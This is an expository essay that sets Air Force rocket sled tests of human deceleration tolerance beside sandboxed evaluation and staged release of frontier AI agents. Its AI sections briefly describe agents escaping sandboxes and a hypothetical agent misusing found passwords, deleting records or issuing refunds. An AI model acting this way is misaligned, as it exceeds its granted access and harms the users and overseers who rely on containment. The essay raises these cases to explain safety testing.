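# Rocket Sled Tests of Human Tolerance and the Staged Testing of High-Risk AI Systems

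## What rocket sleds tested, and what AI developers test before release

A rocket sled is a platform that slides along a straight track, with rockets to push it and brakes to stop it. From 1947, the US Air Force ran sleds carrying dummies, animals and volunteers in the deserts of California and New Mexico to find out how violent a stop a human body could survive. Companies that build the most capable AI systems similarly want to learn how a powerful and partly unpredictable system behaves before people depend on it, so they test it in closed computing environments and then open it to the public in steps. Whether the sled tests hold lessons for AI testing is an open question. The comparison is an analogy, and no established doctrine of AI safety is based on it.

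### The 18 g limit

Engineers and doctors who study crashes measure sudden acceleration and deceleration in g. One g is the acceleration that gravity gives a falling object at the Earth's surface, about 9.8 metres per second squared, or a gain of roughly 35 kilometres per hour every second. Deceleration is the rate at which speed falls, so the average over a stop is the change in speed divided by the time the stop takes.

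The brakes on the first Air Force sled could slow it from 150 to 75 miles per hour in a fifth of a second, according to a magazine history by Nick Spark. Losing 33.5 metres per second in 0.2 seconds is a deceleration of about 168 metres per second squared, or 17 g. During that time, an 80-kilogram rider would press on the harness as hard as a weight of nearly 1.4 tonnes.

In the mid-1940s, people were not expected to survive much more than 17 g. Textbooks put the limit of human tolerance at 18 g, according to Popular Science's *John Paul Stapp, a Real Life Rocket (Sled) Man*, while Edwards Air Force Base's *This week in Edwards history* (2018) gives the medical wisdom of the time as 17 to 18 g. David Hill, who ran the equipment that radioed measurements back from the sled, recalled in an interview for Spark's *The Fastest Man on Earth* (2003) that a visitor from the Massachusetts Institute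 of Technology had warned the team that 18 g would break every bone in a person's body.

Aircraft designers accepted the limit and built military cockpits to withstand an 18 g impact, seeing little point in making them stronger if the pilot would be dead anyway. Time's *The Fastest Man on Earth* (1955), which shares its title with Spark's later article, gives the same reasoning but a different figure. It reports that manufacturers built fighters for an expected stress of 9 g because engineers and most doctors thought the body could take no more. The two figures may describe different loads, with 9 g referring to hard manoeuvring and 18 g to a crash.

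The Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio, which commissioned the sled, at first planned to put only dummies on it. Spark explains that because 18 g was thought to be lethal, even milder runs with people did not seem worth the risk. The research eventually showed that people could survive 18 g.

### Crashes that did not fit

Accidents during the Second World War had already given the laboratory reasons for doubt. Some Navy pilots had crashed at very high speed into other aircraft, or into the superstructure on an aircraft carrier's deck, and had walked away from impacts that should have killed them. The laboratory also kept receiving reports of mild crash landings in which the pilot died after his seat broke loose or his harness failed. Many of its staff, Spark writes, suspected that the pilots who died in these mild crashes had survived the impact but were killed when the cockpit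 collapsed. According to his entry in SNAC, an online catalogue of archival records, John Paul Stapp, a flight surgeon who joined the laboratory in 1946, also became convinced that there was a pattern in who died and who survived in crashes that looked equally violent.

If they were right, some of the evidence for the 18 g rule was a result of the rule itself. Suppose a seat tears loose at around 18 g. In any harder crash, the pilot is thrown into the instrument panel, and another death above 18 g goes into the accident files. Someone who reads only the files will conclude that the force on the pilot's body was fatal, when the cause may have been the seat's bolts failing. More crashes of the same aircraft would not have settled the question, because each would have tested the pilot and the seat together.

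Hugh De Haven, an inventor without a degree, had suspected something similar much earlier. Ramsey (2015) recounts in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* that De Haven was the only survivor of a 1917 mid-air collision between two training aircraft, at a time when most people thought such accidents unsurvivable and attributed any exception to luck. In the 1930s he began to study falls. He observed what happened to eggs that fell ten feet onto foam, and he collected newspaper reports of eight people's falls and calculated the forces on each person. His 1942 paper on survival in falls from 50 to 150 feet concluded that the body can briefly withstand about 200 g, eleven times the textbook limit, if the force acts across its long axis.

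The paper led to the founding of a crash injury project at Cornell University Medical Center in March 1942, with De Haven as director. Its staff used a standard reporting system so that they could compare injuries across many accidents. As late as 1941, New York's chief medical examiner had objected that no two humans were alike, so nobody could generalise about injuries from one person to another. The volume of data at Cornell partly overcame this objection, but it still has some force against any figure based on a few individuals, including figures from the sled tests, which had few volunteers.

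A more practical weakness in the evidence from accidents and falls was that nobody had measured the forces as they happened. De Haven had to calculate them afterwards, and small errors matter in such a calculation because halving the stopping distance doubles the average deceleration. His cases were strong evidence that 18 g was too low as a general limit, but designers could not use them to determine how strong to make a seat.

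### Why the Air Force tested on the ground

A rocket sled let experimenters choose the force of a crash in advance and record it as it occurred. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop “Gee-Whizz” Decelerator Sled*, the team could set the speed and deceleration by changing the number of rockets and brake shoes, up to a design limit of 50 g. They could repeat a run with a different harness and compare the two. They could also examine a broken part and replace it before the next run, which is much harder after an aircraft crash.

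Besides surviving crashes, pilots needed a safer way to leave an aircraft in an emergency. Bailing out was already dangerous at wartime speeds, and aircraft were getting faster. A US Army survey of bail-outs in 1942 found that 12.5 per cent had been fatal and another 45.5 per cent had caused injury. The ejection seat, which fires the pilot clear of the aircraft, was a possible solution, but American doctors knew very little about how it would affect the pilot. Time reports that after the war, everything the Air Force knew about ejection seats came from a captured German handbook.

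First Sergeant Lawrence Lambert made the first American in-flight ejection in August 1946. He left the aircraft at more than 300 miles per hour and experienced 12 to 14 g, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Enlisted Airmen on the Cutting Edge*. Time, apparently describing the same flight with somewhat different figures, gives the jumper's entire report as "Jeez, watta whoomp!" Lambert's jump showed that a person could survive an ejection, but one success could not show how much margin he had or what would happen at twice the speed.

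By the early 1950s, the gap between the aircraft engineers could design and what doctors knew about their effects on people had widened. In *History of Research in Space Biology and Biodynamics* (1958), the Air Force historian David Bushnell describes the dangers of leaving an aircraft near or above the speed of sound. The pilot faced the ejection itself, then windblast (the air pressure that strikes a person suddenly exposed at high speed) and deceleration from air drag, and then, quite possibly, violent tumbling and spinning. Any one of these could injure or kill. Some aircraft could already fly faster than sound and above 45,000 feet, but the available escape systems were either inadequate for such flight or unproven in it. Bushnell calls this another case of a lag that aeromedical scientists often deplored.

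A directive of April 1953 stated that the limits the tests established would determine the design of escape devices and help decide whether a particular aircraft needed an open ejection seat or an enclosed capsule. A single number like 18 g was of little use for that purpose. As Bushnell notes, peak force was only one of the factors under study. Duration also mattered, as did the rate of onset, which is how fast the acceleration builds up. A force that climbs to 20 g in a tenth of a second has a rate of onset of 200 g per second. The falls De Haven studied had suggested that direction mattered too, and wartime crashes had suggested the same of the harness. Tolerance here means the exposure a body can take at a stated level of injury, for a given direction, duration, rate of onset and harness. The old limit, at least as people later remembered it, specified almost none of these conditions.

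Stapp, who had a medical degree and a doctorate in biophysics, led the work at both main sites. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *Dr. John Stapp* records that he joined the deceleration project in March 1947. The first sled, the Gee Whiz, ran from April 1947 to June 1951 on a 2,000-foot track at Muroc, later Edwards Air Force Base, in the Mojave Desert. In April 1953 Stapp took charge of the Aeromedical Field Laboratory at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, which had a longer track and could reproduce more of the conditions of a high-speed escape.

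Stapp told Time that "the men at the mahogany desks" had believed the body would never take more than 18 g. Once people began to ride the sled, they soon exceeded that limit, and by the summer of 1948 Stapp himself had gone to about 35 g.

### What AI developers test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract, explaining a blood test and writing a computer program. Its developer cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do, which is one reason to test it after training. Many frontier models also work as agents, which means they have tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through a task over many steps on their own.

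Suppose the owner of an online bookshop asks an agent to find out why some customers pay the wrong sales tax. The agent finds the tax calculation in the shop's code, tries it on a few past orders and discovers that it treats audiobooks as printed books. It corrects the code, runs the shop's tests and writes the owner a short note about the change. The owner has not approved each step and may not be watching. With the same access, the agent could also have deleted the order records, issued refunds, or used a password it found in a file to log in to the payment company.

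Before release, the developer wants to know whether the agent can make the repair and whether it stays within the job. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To evaluate the agent on the bookshop task, testers might build a copy of the shop with invented customers and a mock payment server, a program that replies as a payment company would but moves no money. These stand-ins replace the people and systems that would be at risk in real use, as a dummy replaces a pilot. Each attempt at the task is called a run. Because a model may act differently from one run to the next, the testers would repeat the task many times and count how often the agent made the repair and how often it went beyond the job.

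They would do this in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program's effects away from other systems. Most importantly, the agent should not reach a production system, which is a live system that real users or organisations depend on. But a sandbox is made of software and settings that people can get wrong, and in several evaluations in 2026 the isolation failed.

In public use, a model has filters, instructions and monitoring around it as safeguards. Testers often switch these off to learn the full extent of what the model can do, since a refusal would hide an ability. The version they test can therefore be more dangerous than the one the public will get.

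Even a careful evaluation covers a small part of what users will ask for, so developers commonly follow it with a staged release. They extend the system to more users or settings, or give it more powers, one step at a time. The bookshop agent might first work only for the developer's own staff, then for a few hundred shops whose owners must confirm every change, and later for any shop, with permission to issue refunds. At each step the developer decides whether to continue, wait or turn back, though turning back does not recover refunds the agent has already issued.

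### The parts to compare

Rocket sled researchers and AI developers both try to learn about a dangerous system before others have to rely on it. Which of the sled researchers' practices carry over to frontier AI?

Rocket sled engineers built the source of the danger and could set its strength, so the main unknown was the human body, whereas in an AI evaluation it is the system the developers have built. A sled run mainly endangered its rider, but an agent that gets out of its sandbox can harm people who have never heard of the test. Sled results were also likely to stay valid for longer. Bushnell quotes Stapp's remark that the human body came in only two models, male and female, with "no immediate prospects of a new design", so his findings ought to provide permanent standards. AI developers replace their models often, sometimes within months.

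Five parts of the practice lend themselves to comparison.

| Part | On the sled track | In frontier AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | What kept a failed run from hurting anyone else | What keeps an agent's actions inside the sandbox |
| Stand-ins and steps | Dummies, animals and volunteers, at rising exposures | Mock servers and simulated users, then real users in stages |
| Stopping | The injury or fault that ended a run or a series | The result that halts an evaluation or a release |
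| Prediction | How well sled results matched real crashes and ejections | How well behaviour in a test matches behaviour in use |
| Approval | Who allowed a run, and who bore its risk | Who allows a test or a release, and who bears its risk |

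## How a sled track confined a dangerous test

Northrop Aircraft designed the first sled track at Edwards in 1944 to launch American missiles similar to the German V-1 flying bomb, but workers finished it only in the summer of 1945. According to Bushnell's *Origin and Operation of the First Holloman Track*, nobody ever used it for that purpose. That left the Air Force with 2,000 feet of straight, heavy rail in the desert. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *Rocket Sled World Record* explains that sleds carried equipment that engineers considered too hazardous to try first in a piloted aircraft. It describes the tracks as isolated, level and straight, which helped confine a failed test.

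### Rails, slippers and rockets

The Gee Whiz was a frame of welded tubes, 15 feet long and 6.5 feet wide, that weighed about 1,500 pounds. Instead of wheels it had slippers, metal shoes that slide along the rail. Slippers can also hold a sled down. On a later and much shorter track at Holloman, which Chandler (1967) describes in *The Daisy Decelerator*, the slippers wrapped around three-quarters of each round steel rail and left a gap only for the rail's supports. Unless something breaks, a sled held this way can leave the track only at its ends.

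A rack at the back of the Gee Whiz held up to four rocket bottles, the kind used to help heavy aircraft take off from short runways. Each produced 5,000 pounds of thrust. One bottle took the sled to about 90 miles per hour and three took it to about 200, according to Spark. A solid-fuel rocket burns until its fuel is gone, so the crew chose the speed when they loaded the rack and could not change it afterwards.

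The sled then ran into 45 feet of hydraulic friction brakes, whose pressure the crew could adjust separately from the rockets. The length of the brakes limited how long the force could last. A sled that enters at 220 feet per second (150 miles per hour) and slows evenly over 45 feet stops in 0.41 seconds. Bushnell reports that the longest deceleration in the human runs at Edwards lasted 0.42 seconds. Stapp needed a different brake to study the longer deceleration that air drag causes after a high-speed ejection.

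### Braking with water

The track at Holloman was 3,550 feet long, and a water trough ran along 3,000 feet of it. A scoop on the sled dipped into the trough and threw water out to the side, which slowed the sled. A faster scoop meets more water each second and throws it harder, so the braking force rises with the square of the speed. If the water were equally deep throughout, the force would be greatest at the start and would drop to a quarter of that once the sled had lost half its speed.

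Crews controlled the depth with dams of masonite, a kind of hardboard, an eighth of an inch thick. The track sloped very slightly upwards, so even a uniform stop needed many dams. By varying the depth along the track, crews could change how hard, how long and how suddenly the sled braked.

The trough was so long because the track's first user, Northrop, needed a brake for the Snark, a pilotless bomber that weighed between 30,000 and 40,000 pounds with its launch sled and fuel. If a launch failed and the missile stayed on the sled, the brake would have to stop both. Stapp's test sled, Sonic Wind Number 1, weighed only 2,000 pounds, so a brake of that size could stop it very hard. This was part of the reason he chose Holloman over a 10,000-foot track at Edwards.

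A separate sled behind Sonic Wind carried up to twelve rockets, each with 4,500 pounds of thrust, and dropped away when they had burned out. Bushnell's figures for three runs in 1954 show how far the crew could vary speed and force independently.

| Run | Rockets | Windshield | Top speed (feet per second) | Peak deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 6 | Solid panel | 615 | 22 g |
| 20 August | 11 | Doors that opened during the run | 736 | 12 g |
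| 10 December | 9 | None | 937 | 40 g |

The August run was faster than the March run but stopped much more gently, because the crew was studying windblast and wanted as little deceleration as possible. It used more rockets than the December run but was slower because the doors and their frame were heavy.

The crew had less freedom to choose the duration, because at a steady deceleration the time to stop is the speed divided by the deceleration. To sustain 25 g for a full second, a sled must enter the brake at 245 metres per second or faster. Doubling the speed at the same deceleration doubles the stopping time but quadruples the stopping distance, so longer exposures required longer tracks. The Air Force extended the Holloman track to about 5,000 feet in 1956 and then built one of 35,000 feet, or nearly 11 kilometres.

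The rate of onset depended on how abruptly the sled met the water. In the December run it was 600 g per second, so the force climbed to 25 g in about 0.04 seconds. The sled covered about 12 metres in that time, so the water level over that short stretch determined how sudden the stop was.

### The stop from 937 feet per second

On 10 December 1954 the sled slowed from 937 feet per second (286 metres per second) to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average deceleration of 204 metres per second squared, or about 21 g. If the braking had been uniform, the sled would have averaged 143 metres per second during the stop and travelled about 200 metres.

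The instruments recorded a harsher deceleration, with a plateau of about 1.1 seconds that averaged more than 25 g and peaks of 35 and 40 g. A plateau of 25 g for 1.1 seconds removes 270 of the 286 metres per second. That leaves 16 for the other 0.3 seconds, an average of about 5 g. This fits well with Spark's account, in which the rocket sled tore away at the first stretch of water and the front sled continued for several hundred feet, "hardly slowing at all", before it reached the second. A sled that loses little speed at first has to lose nearly all of it later, in less time. If the gentle part came first, the whole stop would have taken about 230 metres instead of 200.

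The peaks above the plateau were too brief to affect the total much. Steps in the water level between dams or vibration in the frame could have caused them. But the difference between 21 and 40 g matters a good deal to the person on the sled, and a calculation from speed and stopping time alone would not have revealed it.

The sled stopped 32 feet from the end of the track, a distance it would have covered in about a thirtieth of a second at top speed. In 1949, when the construction contract came in below the estimate, Holloman planner Jesse Zabriskie had proposed a longer track, partly to provide a "greater safety factor" in stopping, but his superiors did not take the advice.

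### The Daisy Track

Holloman's other track for this work was only 120 feet long when it opened in 1955. Its designers meant to drive the sled with compressed air, so people named it the Daisy Track after a popular air rifle. Until the air gun entered service in 1960, crews used the explosive cartridges that fire ejection seats. To change the impact speed with the cartridges, crews had to move the sled's starting point so that friction slowed it more or less before it reached the brake. With the air gun, they only had to change the air pressure.

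The brake was a cylinder of water, closed at one end and sealed at the other with a thin plastic membrane. A piston on the front of the sled broke through the membrane and forced the water out through a row of holes. Before each run, the crew screwed plugs of various sizes into the holes. As the piston advanced, it covered one hole after another, so the area left open at each point determined how hard the sled braked there.

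Chandler sets out the calculation. To slow a sled of weight W at G times gravity, the water must push back with a force of W × G. Its pressure, p, is that force divided by the area of the piston, S. Water at that pressure leaves a hole at a speed of √(2gp/w), where w is the weight of a cubic foot of water and g is the acceleration of gravity. A piston moving at speed V displaces S × V of water every second, and all of it has to get out through the open holes. Their combined area must therefore be:

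A = S × V ÷ √(2gp/w)

Suppose a sled and rider weigh 2,225 pounds together and enter the brake at 100 feet per second. At a steady 40 g, they stop in 3.9 feet, just inside the brake's 4 feet. For a piston 6 inches across, the formula gives about 4 square inches of open hole at the start. The required area is proportional to the speed, so it halves by 2.9 feet, where the sled has lost half its speed. Real holes did not follow the formula exactly, and some worked as if they were only half their actual size, so the crew could use the result only as an approximation.

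At a given setting, the equipment produced nearly the same run each time, with standard deviations in Chandler's tests of 1.6 per cent for speed and 3.5 per cent for deceleration. A run cost only 100 to 150 dollars, compared with several thousand on the long track, so researchers could afford to repeat tests.

### Recording a run

The December 1954 sled carried three film cameras, two facing the rider and one pointing backwards. Six radio channels sent measurements to the ground: one for air pressure, one for an accelerometer on the sled's frame, two for accelerometers on the rider, and two for the tension in the shoulder and lap straps. Spark adds that a crew member fitted the rider with a rubber bite block holding an accelerometer, which would have followed the head's movement more closely than one on the chest.

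The instruments were in several places because the sled, the seat and the body slow down differently. The straps stretch, so the chest keeps moving for a moment after the seat begins to slow, and then has to stop in less time. A g figure therefore means little without the instrument's position. Spark gives the peak for the December run as 46.2 g, while Bushnell gives 40. Neither says which accelerometer he is quoting, and that alone could explain the difference.

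The highest deceleration recorded on the Daisy Track was 83 g, measured at the rider's chest in May 1958. Bushnell says it lasted a tenth of a second, but it must have been a brief peak. For the sled itself to slow at 83 g for that long, it would have had to enter the brake at about 81 metres per second, and even the air gun that came later could drive it to only about 53.

The sled's own motion on the long track was measured separately, at first with magnets on the sled that induced a pulse in coils at fifty-foot intervals. In 1953 Holloman's engineers replaced these with an electronic system called Sleran, which had a station every ten feet. Vibration broke the part mounted on the sled, summer rains disrupted the stations, and a survey found that some stations were not at their recorded positions. Fixed cameras beside the track remained as a backup.

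The Daisy sled was never far from the laboratory, so it could trail a cable connected to a fifty-channel recorder. By 1967 the facility also had cameras that took up to 2,000 pictures a second and an X-ray machine that could show where a subject's organs were during the impact. Film was ready within an hour and the recorder's traces within minutes, so researchers could look at the data from one run before starting the next, even on days with eight or ten runs.

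### What broke

On the first run of the Gee Whiz, on 30 April 1947, the brakes and the backup restraint both failed, and the sled slid off the track into the desert. The sled was carrying a dummy and suffered little damage. A row of steel teeth that was supposed to trip the brake cams had broken off. Northrop's engineers made the teeth stronger, and then the cams broke. Similar faults continued all summer.

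On another run that year, the brakes locked suddenly. Spark and Time both report that the dummy, held by only a light belt, went through an inch-thick pine windshield and landed 710 feet down the track. The sled stayed on its rails, but the rails could not confine anything that came loose from it.

A sled on the track could even reverse direction. In an experiment there before Stapp arrived, engineers tried to stop a sled with rockets that fired against its motion. The rockets stopped it, then drove it backward off the end where it had started.

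At Holloman, an early attempt to launch a dummy Snark destroyed both the missile and its sled just after ignition. In April 1952 a sled carrying equipment for a weapons test ran off the end of the track and kept going for about 1,300 feet. That October a slipper bolt failed on a similar sled, and the sled dropped onto the track. Three of Sonic Wind's six rockets misfired on its first practice run in November 1953.

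On 21 March 1956, Sonic Wind, the sled that had carried Stapp fifteen months earlier, became airborne shortly after entering the water, apparently because a slipper had failed. Bushnell records that it was "completely destroyed". Spark dates the accident to June and calls the sled severely damaged, but Bushnell worked from the base's own reports. The run was part of a series that exposed chimpanzees to forces of up to 80 g. Stapp had described every component of the sled as designed for 100 g, with a safety factor of 1.5, so the sled should have withstood the force at which it failed.

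The staff responded more cautiously when they had doubts about the Daisy sled. Early in 1957, the division in charge of Holloman's tracks feared that heavy loads had weakened it, although nothing had broken. The sled was out of use for about a month while technicians X-rayed it, and it returned to service after they found no cracks or metal fatigue. Brakes also wore out, and the Air Force Flight Test Center's *Water Brake Trough Replacement* describes how a contractor at Edwards had to replace a trough in 1960 after repeated sled impacts damaged it.

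### Why the damage stayed near the track

These accidents wrecked sleds, missiles and pieces of track, and some injured or killed animals. The accounts include no reports of harm to anyone away from the track. Confining the test to a track did not protect the rider, but it protected everyone else even when the brakes failed.

One reason is that the sled's energy was finite and the crew knew how much it had. A 2,000-pound sled at 937 feet per second has about 37 megajoules of kinetic energy, slightly more than the chemical energy in a litre of petrol. That is enough to kill anyone in its way, but the sled could not gain any more once the rockets had burned out. An engineer could calculate a limit on how far it could fly without knowing what would go wrong. An object launched at that speed and at the best angle, without air drag, lands about 8 kilometres away. Drag would bring a real sled down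 far sooner, as the 1,300-foot overrun suggests.

The rails also fixed the sled's path. People knew where it would go if all went well, and roughly where if the brakes failed, so they could keep out of the way. In the December 1954 run, the last two crew members left the sled about two minutes before firing and hurried to a blockhouse, a concrete shelter beside the track. A siren sounded and two red flares went up.

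A run ended within seconds of ignition, which left little chance for anyone to intervene, so the precautions had to be in place beforehand. The water brake suited this well because the water was already in the trough and the brake needed no signal or decision. The Daisy air gun also relied on precautions set up in advance. A valve kept the compressed air away from the piston until a few seconds before firing, so that people could work around the sled safely, and a mechanical catch prevented the gun from firing if the power failed.

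Finally, no part of the sled was trying to escape, as a program in a sandbox might. A slipper broke because the load on it was too great or the metal too weak, and it was no more likely to break when the blockhouse door was open. When the engineers strengthened the brake's teeth, the cams broke instead because they were the next weakest part. The engineers could go on strengthening one part after another against forces that they could measure and that did not change in response to what they built.

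## From dummies to animals to volunteers: how exposure was raised and when it stopped

By December 1947 the Edwards crew had a sled, the Gee Whiz, that usually stopped where they wanted it to. This was partly thanks to test runs with Oscar Eightball, a 185-pound dummy that rode the sled while the brakes were still failing. George Nichols, Northrop's project manager, told Spark that when he first met Stapp, Stapp patted the dummy and said he would be the test subject himself. He still waited eight months before riding. Spark counts 35 test runs before the first human one, while the Stapp Association's *About John P. Stapp* counts 32 rocket runs with a dummy aboard.

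The dummy runs showed whether the brakes gripped and whether the seat and harness held. A dummy has no blood pressure or eyesight to measure, so Stapp's only information about the effects on a living body came from accident reports, other people's experiments and the 18 g rule, which he doubted.

### Sixteen rides to 35 g

On his first ride Stapp used one rocket and sat facing backwards, so that the seat supported his whole back during the stop. The deceleration was about 10 g. The next day he used three rockets, which more than doubled the speed, so the sled had about five times as much energy to lose while braking. He felt little effect from either ride.

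Over the following months Stapp varied the force, its duration and its rate of onset. After sixteen rides he had reached 35 g, by May 1948 according to the Stapp Association and by August according to Spark. The increase from 10 g on the first ride averaged 1.7 g for each of the next fifteen, but neither account suggests that he raised the force by a fixed amount each time.

At first Stapp let nobody else ride because he feared that volunteers, especially test pilots, would show off and cause a disaster. At least seven other people eventually rode, but Stapp always tried a new combination of settings on himself first. This had the advantage that a physician was describing the symptoms. But it also meant that Stapp decided whether his own symptoms were serious enough to stop, and he badly wanted the next run.

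The symptoms were often serious. The harness cracked Stapp's ribs, and over the series he had several concussions and lost some dental fillings. When he rode facing backwards above 18 g, his vision blurred as blood drained from the front of his eyes. On later runs facing forwards, blood pressed against his retinas and burst small vessels. The series continued despite these injuries. When his superiors saw the results, they ordered him to stop human runs, use chimpanzees instead and stay below 18 g, but according to Spark they relented after reviewing his data.

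Forward-facing runs began in June 1949 with a new, heavier harness. They were harder on the rider because he was held by straps, which cover much less of the body than a seat back. The rider's position also made a large difference. Time's *Science* column reported that a passenger lying head first could take only 7 g for a small fraction of a second without injury, while one lying feet first could take 32 g. People could survive even more with the body at right angles to the motion.

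Stapp suffered one of his worst injuries on a run at 20 g, well below the 35 g he had already taken on earlier rides. Late in 1950 he was testing a harness while sitting on a parachute pack. According to his report, quoted in Time's *Medicine* column, the stop threw his weight onto his palms, which were resting on handholds, and broke his right wrist for the second time. He set the bone himself while walking to the laboratory. His earlier rides were a poor guide to the risk because the seat and the position of his hands were new.

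By the time the series ended in June 1951, the crew had made 74 runs with human riders and more than 80 with chimpanzees. Bushnell singles out two of the human runs. In one, Stapp took about 46 g at a rate of onset of 500 g per second. In the other, a co-worker took more than 38 g at 1,370 g per second, though Spark credits this run to Stapp as well. Both men showed definite signs of shock, but neither had any permanent ill effects. According to Spark, the sled could do little more with four rockets and the brakes at their highest setting. Exposure at Edwards therefore stopped rising at about the limit of the equipment, before anyone had found how much a rider could tolerate.

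### Longer stops at Holloman

When Stapp moved to Holloman, he started again with equipment runs in November 1953. A chimpanzee rode on 28 January 1954, and Stapp followed on 19 March. He had already survived 46 g, but this ride was planned for only about 15 g, held for 0.6 seconds, roughly twice as long as the Edwards sled could sustain that force. The force peaked at 22 g, well above the planned level, and he reported only momentary ill effects.

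The crew took the same approach to windblast for the August ride. They had first tried the windshield doors with a chimpanzee on 9 April, when only one door opened, and they tested the mechanism further before Stapp used it. On 20 August the doors exposed him to an estimated wind pressure of 5.4 pounds per square inch, while the deceleration peaked at just 12 g. His flapping clothes and windblown sand caused minor injuries, but he called it the easiest run he had made.

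In September the crew put a chimpanzee in a seat that spun at 105 revolutions per minute, and exposed the animal to windblast and 45 g at the same time. The chimpanzee was in good condition afterward. The crew still stopped using the tumbling seat, partly because a seat turning on a fixed axle did not move the way a falling pilot does. They also tried a windshield that explosive charges threw clear of the sled, but it killed more than one chimpanzee before it worked properly.

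For the December ride, Stapp had to choose between an unreliable windshield and doors that were too heavy for the speed he wanted. He rode with no windshield, wearing a helmet that covered his whole head, after chimpanzees had made control runs at 600 miles per hour and faster. This time he raised both wind pressure and deceleration instead of holding one down while raising the other. Compared with his earlier Holloman rides, the wind pressure rose from 5.4 to 7.7 pounds per square inch and the peak deceleration from 22 to 40 g. He spent 1.1 seconds at an average of more than 25 g.

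As the sled entered the water, Stapp's vision turned to what he called a "shimmering salmon", and he felt a pain in his eyes like having a molar pulled without anaesthetic. He could see again after about eight and a half minutes. He had two black eyes, strap bruises and blood blisters from the sand, but no lasting damage. Bushnell attributes the eye injuries to the deceleration and considers the effect of the wind negligible by comparison.

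Whether Stapp "tolerated" the ride depends on the definition. Bushnell considers the deceleration humanly tolerable. McKenney (1970), in *Human Tolerance to Abrupt Accelerations*, describes what must be the same run and adds that the rider could stand only for a moment and returned to normal duty after five days. McKenney also quotes a stricter definition from Eiband (1959), who surveyed this research for NASA. By that definition, an exposure is tolerable only if it leaves the person neither debilitated nor injured beyond bruises, superficial cuts and strap abrasions. According to McKenney, most other researchers asked only whether the person could still get out of the wreck. Stapp's ride was not tolerable by Eiband's definition, and it might well not meet the looser one either, because a pilot who cannot see or stay on his feet may be unable to get out.

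### 40 g or 46.2 g

Spark and other popular accounts give a peak of 46.2 g for the December ride, while Bushnell gives only 40 g. The difference could come from different instruments or from confusion with the earlier 46 g run at Edwards. *Evidence for the Utilization of Dynamic Preload in Impact Injury Prevention* (Hearon, Raddin and Brinkley, 1982) lists 45.5 g, measured at the seat, as the most that anyone had tolerated facing forwards on a rocket sled. That figure closely matches the Edwards run, but it would be too low if the December ride had also reached 46.2 g at the seat. The safest reading is that Stapp peaked at about 46 g at Edwards and about 40 g at Holloman in December 1954, and that the Holloman ride was harsher mainly because it lasted longer.

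### Captain Beeding's 83 g

In May 1958 Captain Eli Beeding, who ran the impact research at the Daisy Track, volunteered for a ride there facing backwards, and his chest reached 83 g. He gradually went into shock and recovered within ten minutes. Doctors treated him for sore vertebrae. He thought 83 g was about the limit anyone would accept in that position, and Bushnell writes that Beeding might not have survived facing forwards.

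McKenney reports that the sled itself slowed at only 40 g, for 0.04 seconds. Such a stop removes at most 16 metres per second (35 miles per hour), a speed that a sled can easily reach on a 120-foot track. Beeding's chest reading was twice as high because his body did not slow at the same rate as the sled, which engineers call overshoot. A load applied suddenly to a simple spring produces about the same doubling.

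McKenney's figures for two other backward-facing runs show how much the overshoot could vary.

| Peak at the sled | Peak at the chest | Chest divided by sled |
|---|---|---|
| 35.4 g | 67.0 g | 1.9 |
| 37.5 g | 52.6 g | 1.4 |
| 40 g (Beeding) | 83 g | 2.1 |

The rider on the gentlest of the three sleds had a higher chest reading than the rider on the middle one. Both men were short of breath for four minutes and had back pain for six weeks.

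The Daisy crew suspended one series of runs, which tested a harness for the B-52 bomber, after a run at 35 g put the volunteer in hospital for two days. They treated the injury as a problem with the harness and arranged for it to be redesigned, so nobody had to decide whether 35 g was too much for people in general.

Bushnell wrote in 1958 that no Daisy test had caused more than temporary ill effects. By October of that year there had been 390 runs on the track, most of them with people. But in a forward-facing series that began in July 1959, a run measured at 34.4 g on the sled left a volunteer in shock with several fractured vertebrae. The last of the fourteen forward-facing runs in McKenney's summary appears to be the same one, listed at 39.8 g because he combines the forces in all three directions. Stapp had survived a higher force in the same position at Edwards.

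### What a g figure leaves out

McKenney writes that most researchers agreed on five factors in tolerance: force, duration, rate of onset, direction and restraint. Duration matters, he explains, because it affects the kind of injury. In a stop shorter than about 0.2 seconds, the tissues behave as if they were rigid and may break or tear. Between 0.2 and 3 seconds, the body's fluids have time to move and can burst blood vessels. Beyond 3 seconds, the main problem is that blood no longer reaches the brain. The injuries to Beeding and Stapp fit this reasonably well. Beeding's stop of a few hundredths of a second hurt his spine, and a stop that held Stapp at 25 g for a second filled his eyes with blood.

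These five factors do not fully explain why a volunteer broke his back at 34.4 g when Stapp had survived about 46 g. People and harnesses differ, but Hearon and colleagues also found a difference in what happened just before the stop. After its rockets burned out, a rocket sled coasted towards the brake while air drag and friction slowed it. This early deceleration, which they call dynamic preload, was usually above 1.5 g and in one case peaked at 16.8 g. It was enough to throw the rider forward into the straps, so he had no slack left to take up when the main stop began. On the Daisy Track the early deceleration was only 0.2 to 0.3 g.

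In 1981, researchers tested the effect of preload on nineteen volunteers at 8 and 10 g. Each rider made matched runs on two machines. One braked a moving sled after friction had applied about 0.25 g of preload for about three seconds. The other pushed a sled from rest, with no preload. At 8 g, peak head acceleration was 47 per cent higher without preload. At 10 g it was 31 per cent higher, even though the researchers had deliberately made those pushes slightly weaker than the matching stops. The riders rated an 8 g push from rest about as severe as a 10 g stop on the braked sled.

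Everyone rode the braked sled first, which was a weakness because the order might have affected how they judged the second machine. The order cannot easily explain the instrument readings, though, and the researchers saw the same pattern in baboon cadavers at 50 g. The samples were small, but four of six cadavers had significant injuries without preload, compared with one of six on the braked sled.

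Hearon and colleagues concluded that tolerance figures from rocket sleds needed to be reassessed. Stapp's instruments had measured the force on him accurately enough, but a quarter of a g of friction, which a crew could easily dismiss, changed how the body responded to the much larger force that followed. Someone who applied his figures to a sudden push from rest would have overestimated the margin of safety.

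### What the stand-ins could tell

Researchers exposed animals to forces beyond what a volunteer could accept. At Edwards, chimpanzees took peaks of about 150 g without irreversible injury. The Holloman crew went further in fifteen runs on the lengthened track between October 1956 and March 1957. One chimpanzee facing backwards had only moderate injuries after a peak of 247 g that lasted a thousandth of a second, while another facing forwards died after a peak of 233 g. Stapp later said that significant injuries began at around 135 g, for very short exposures and with the best possible restraint.

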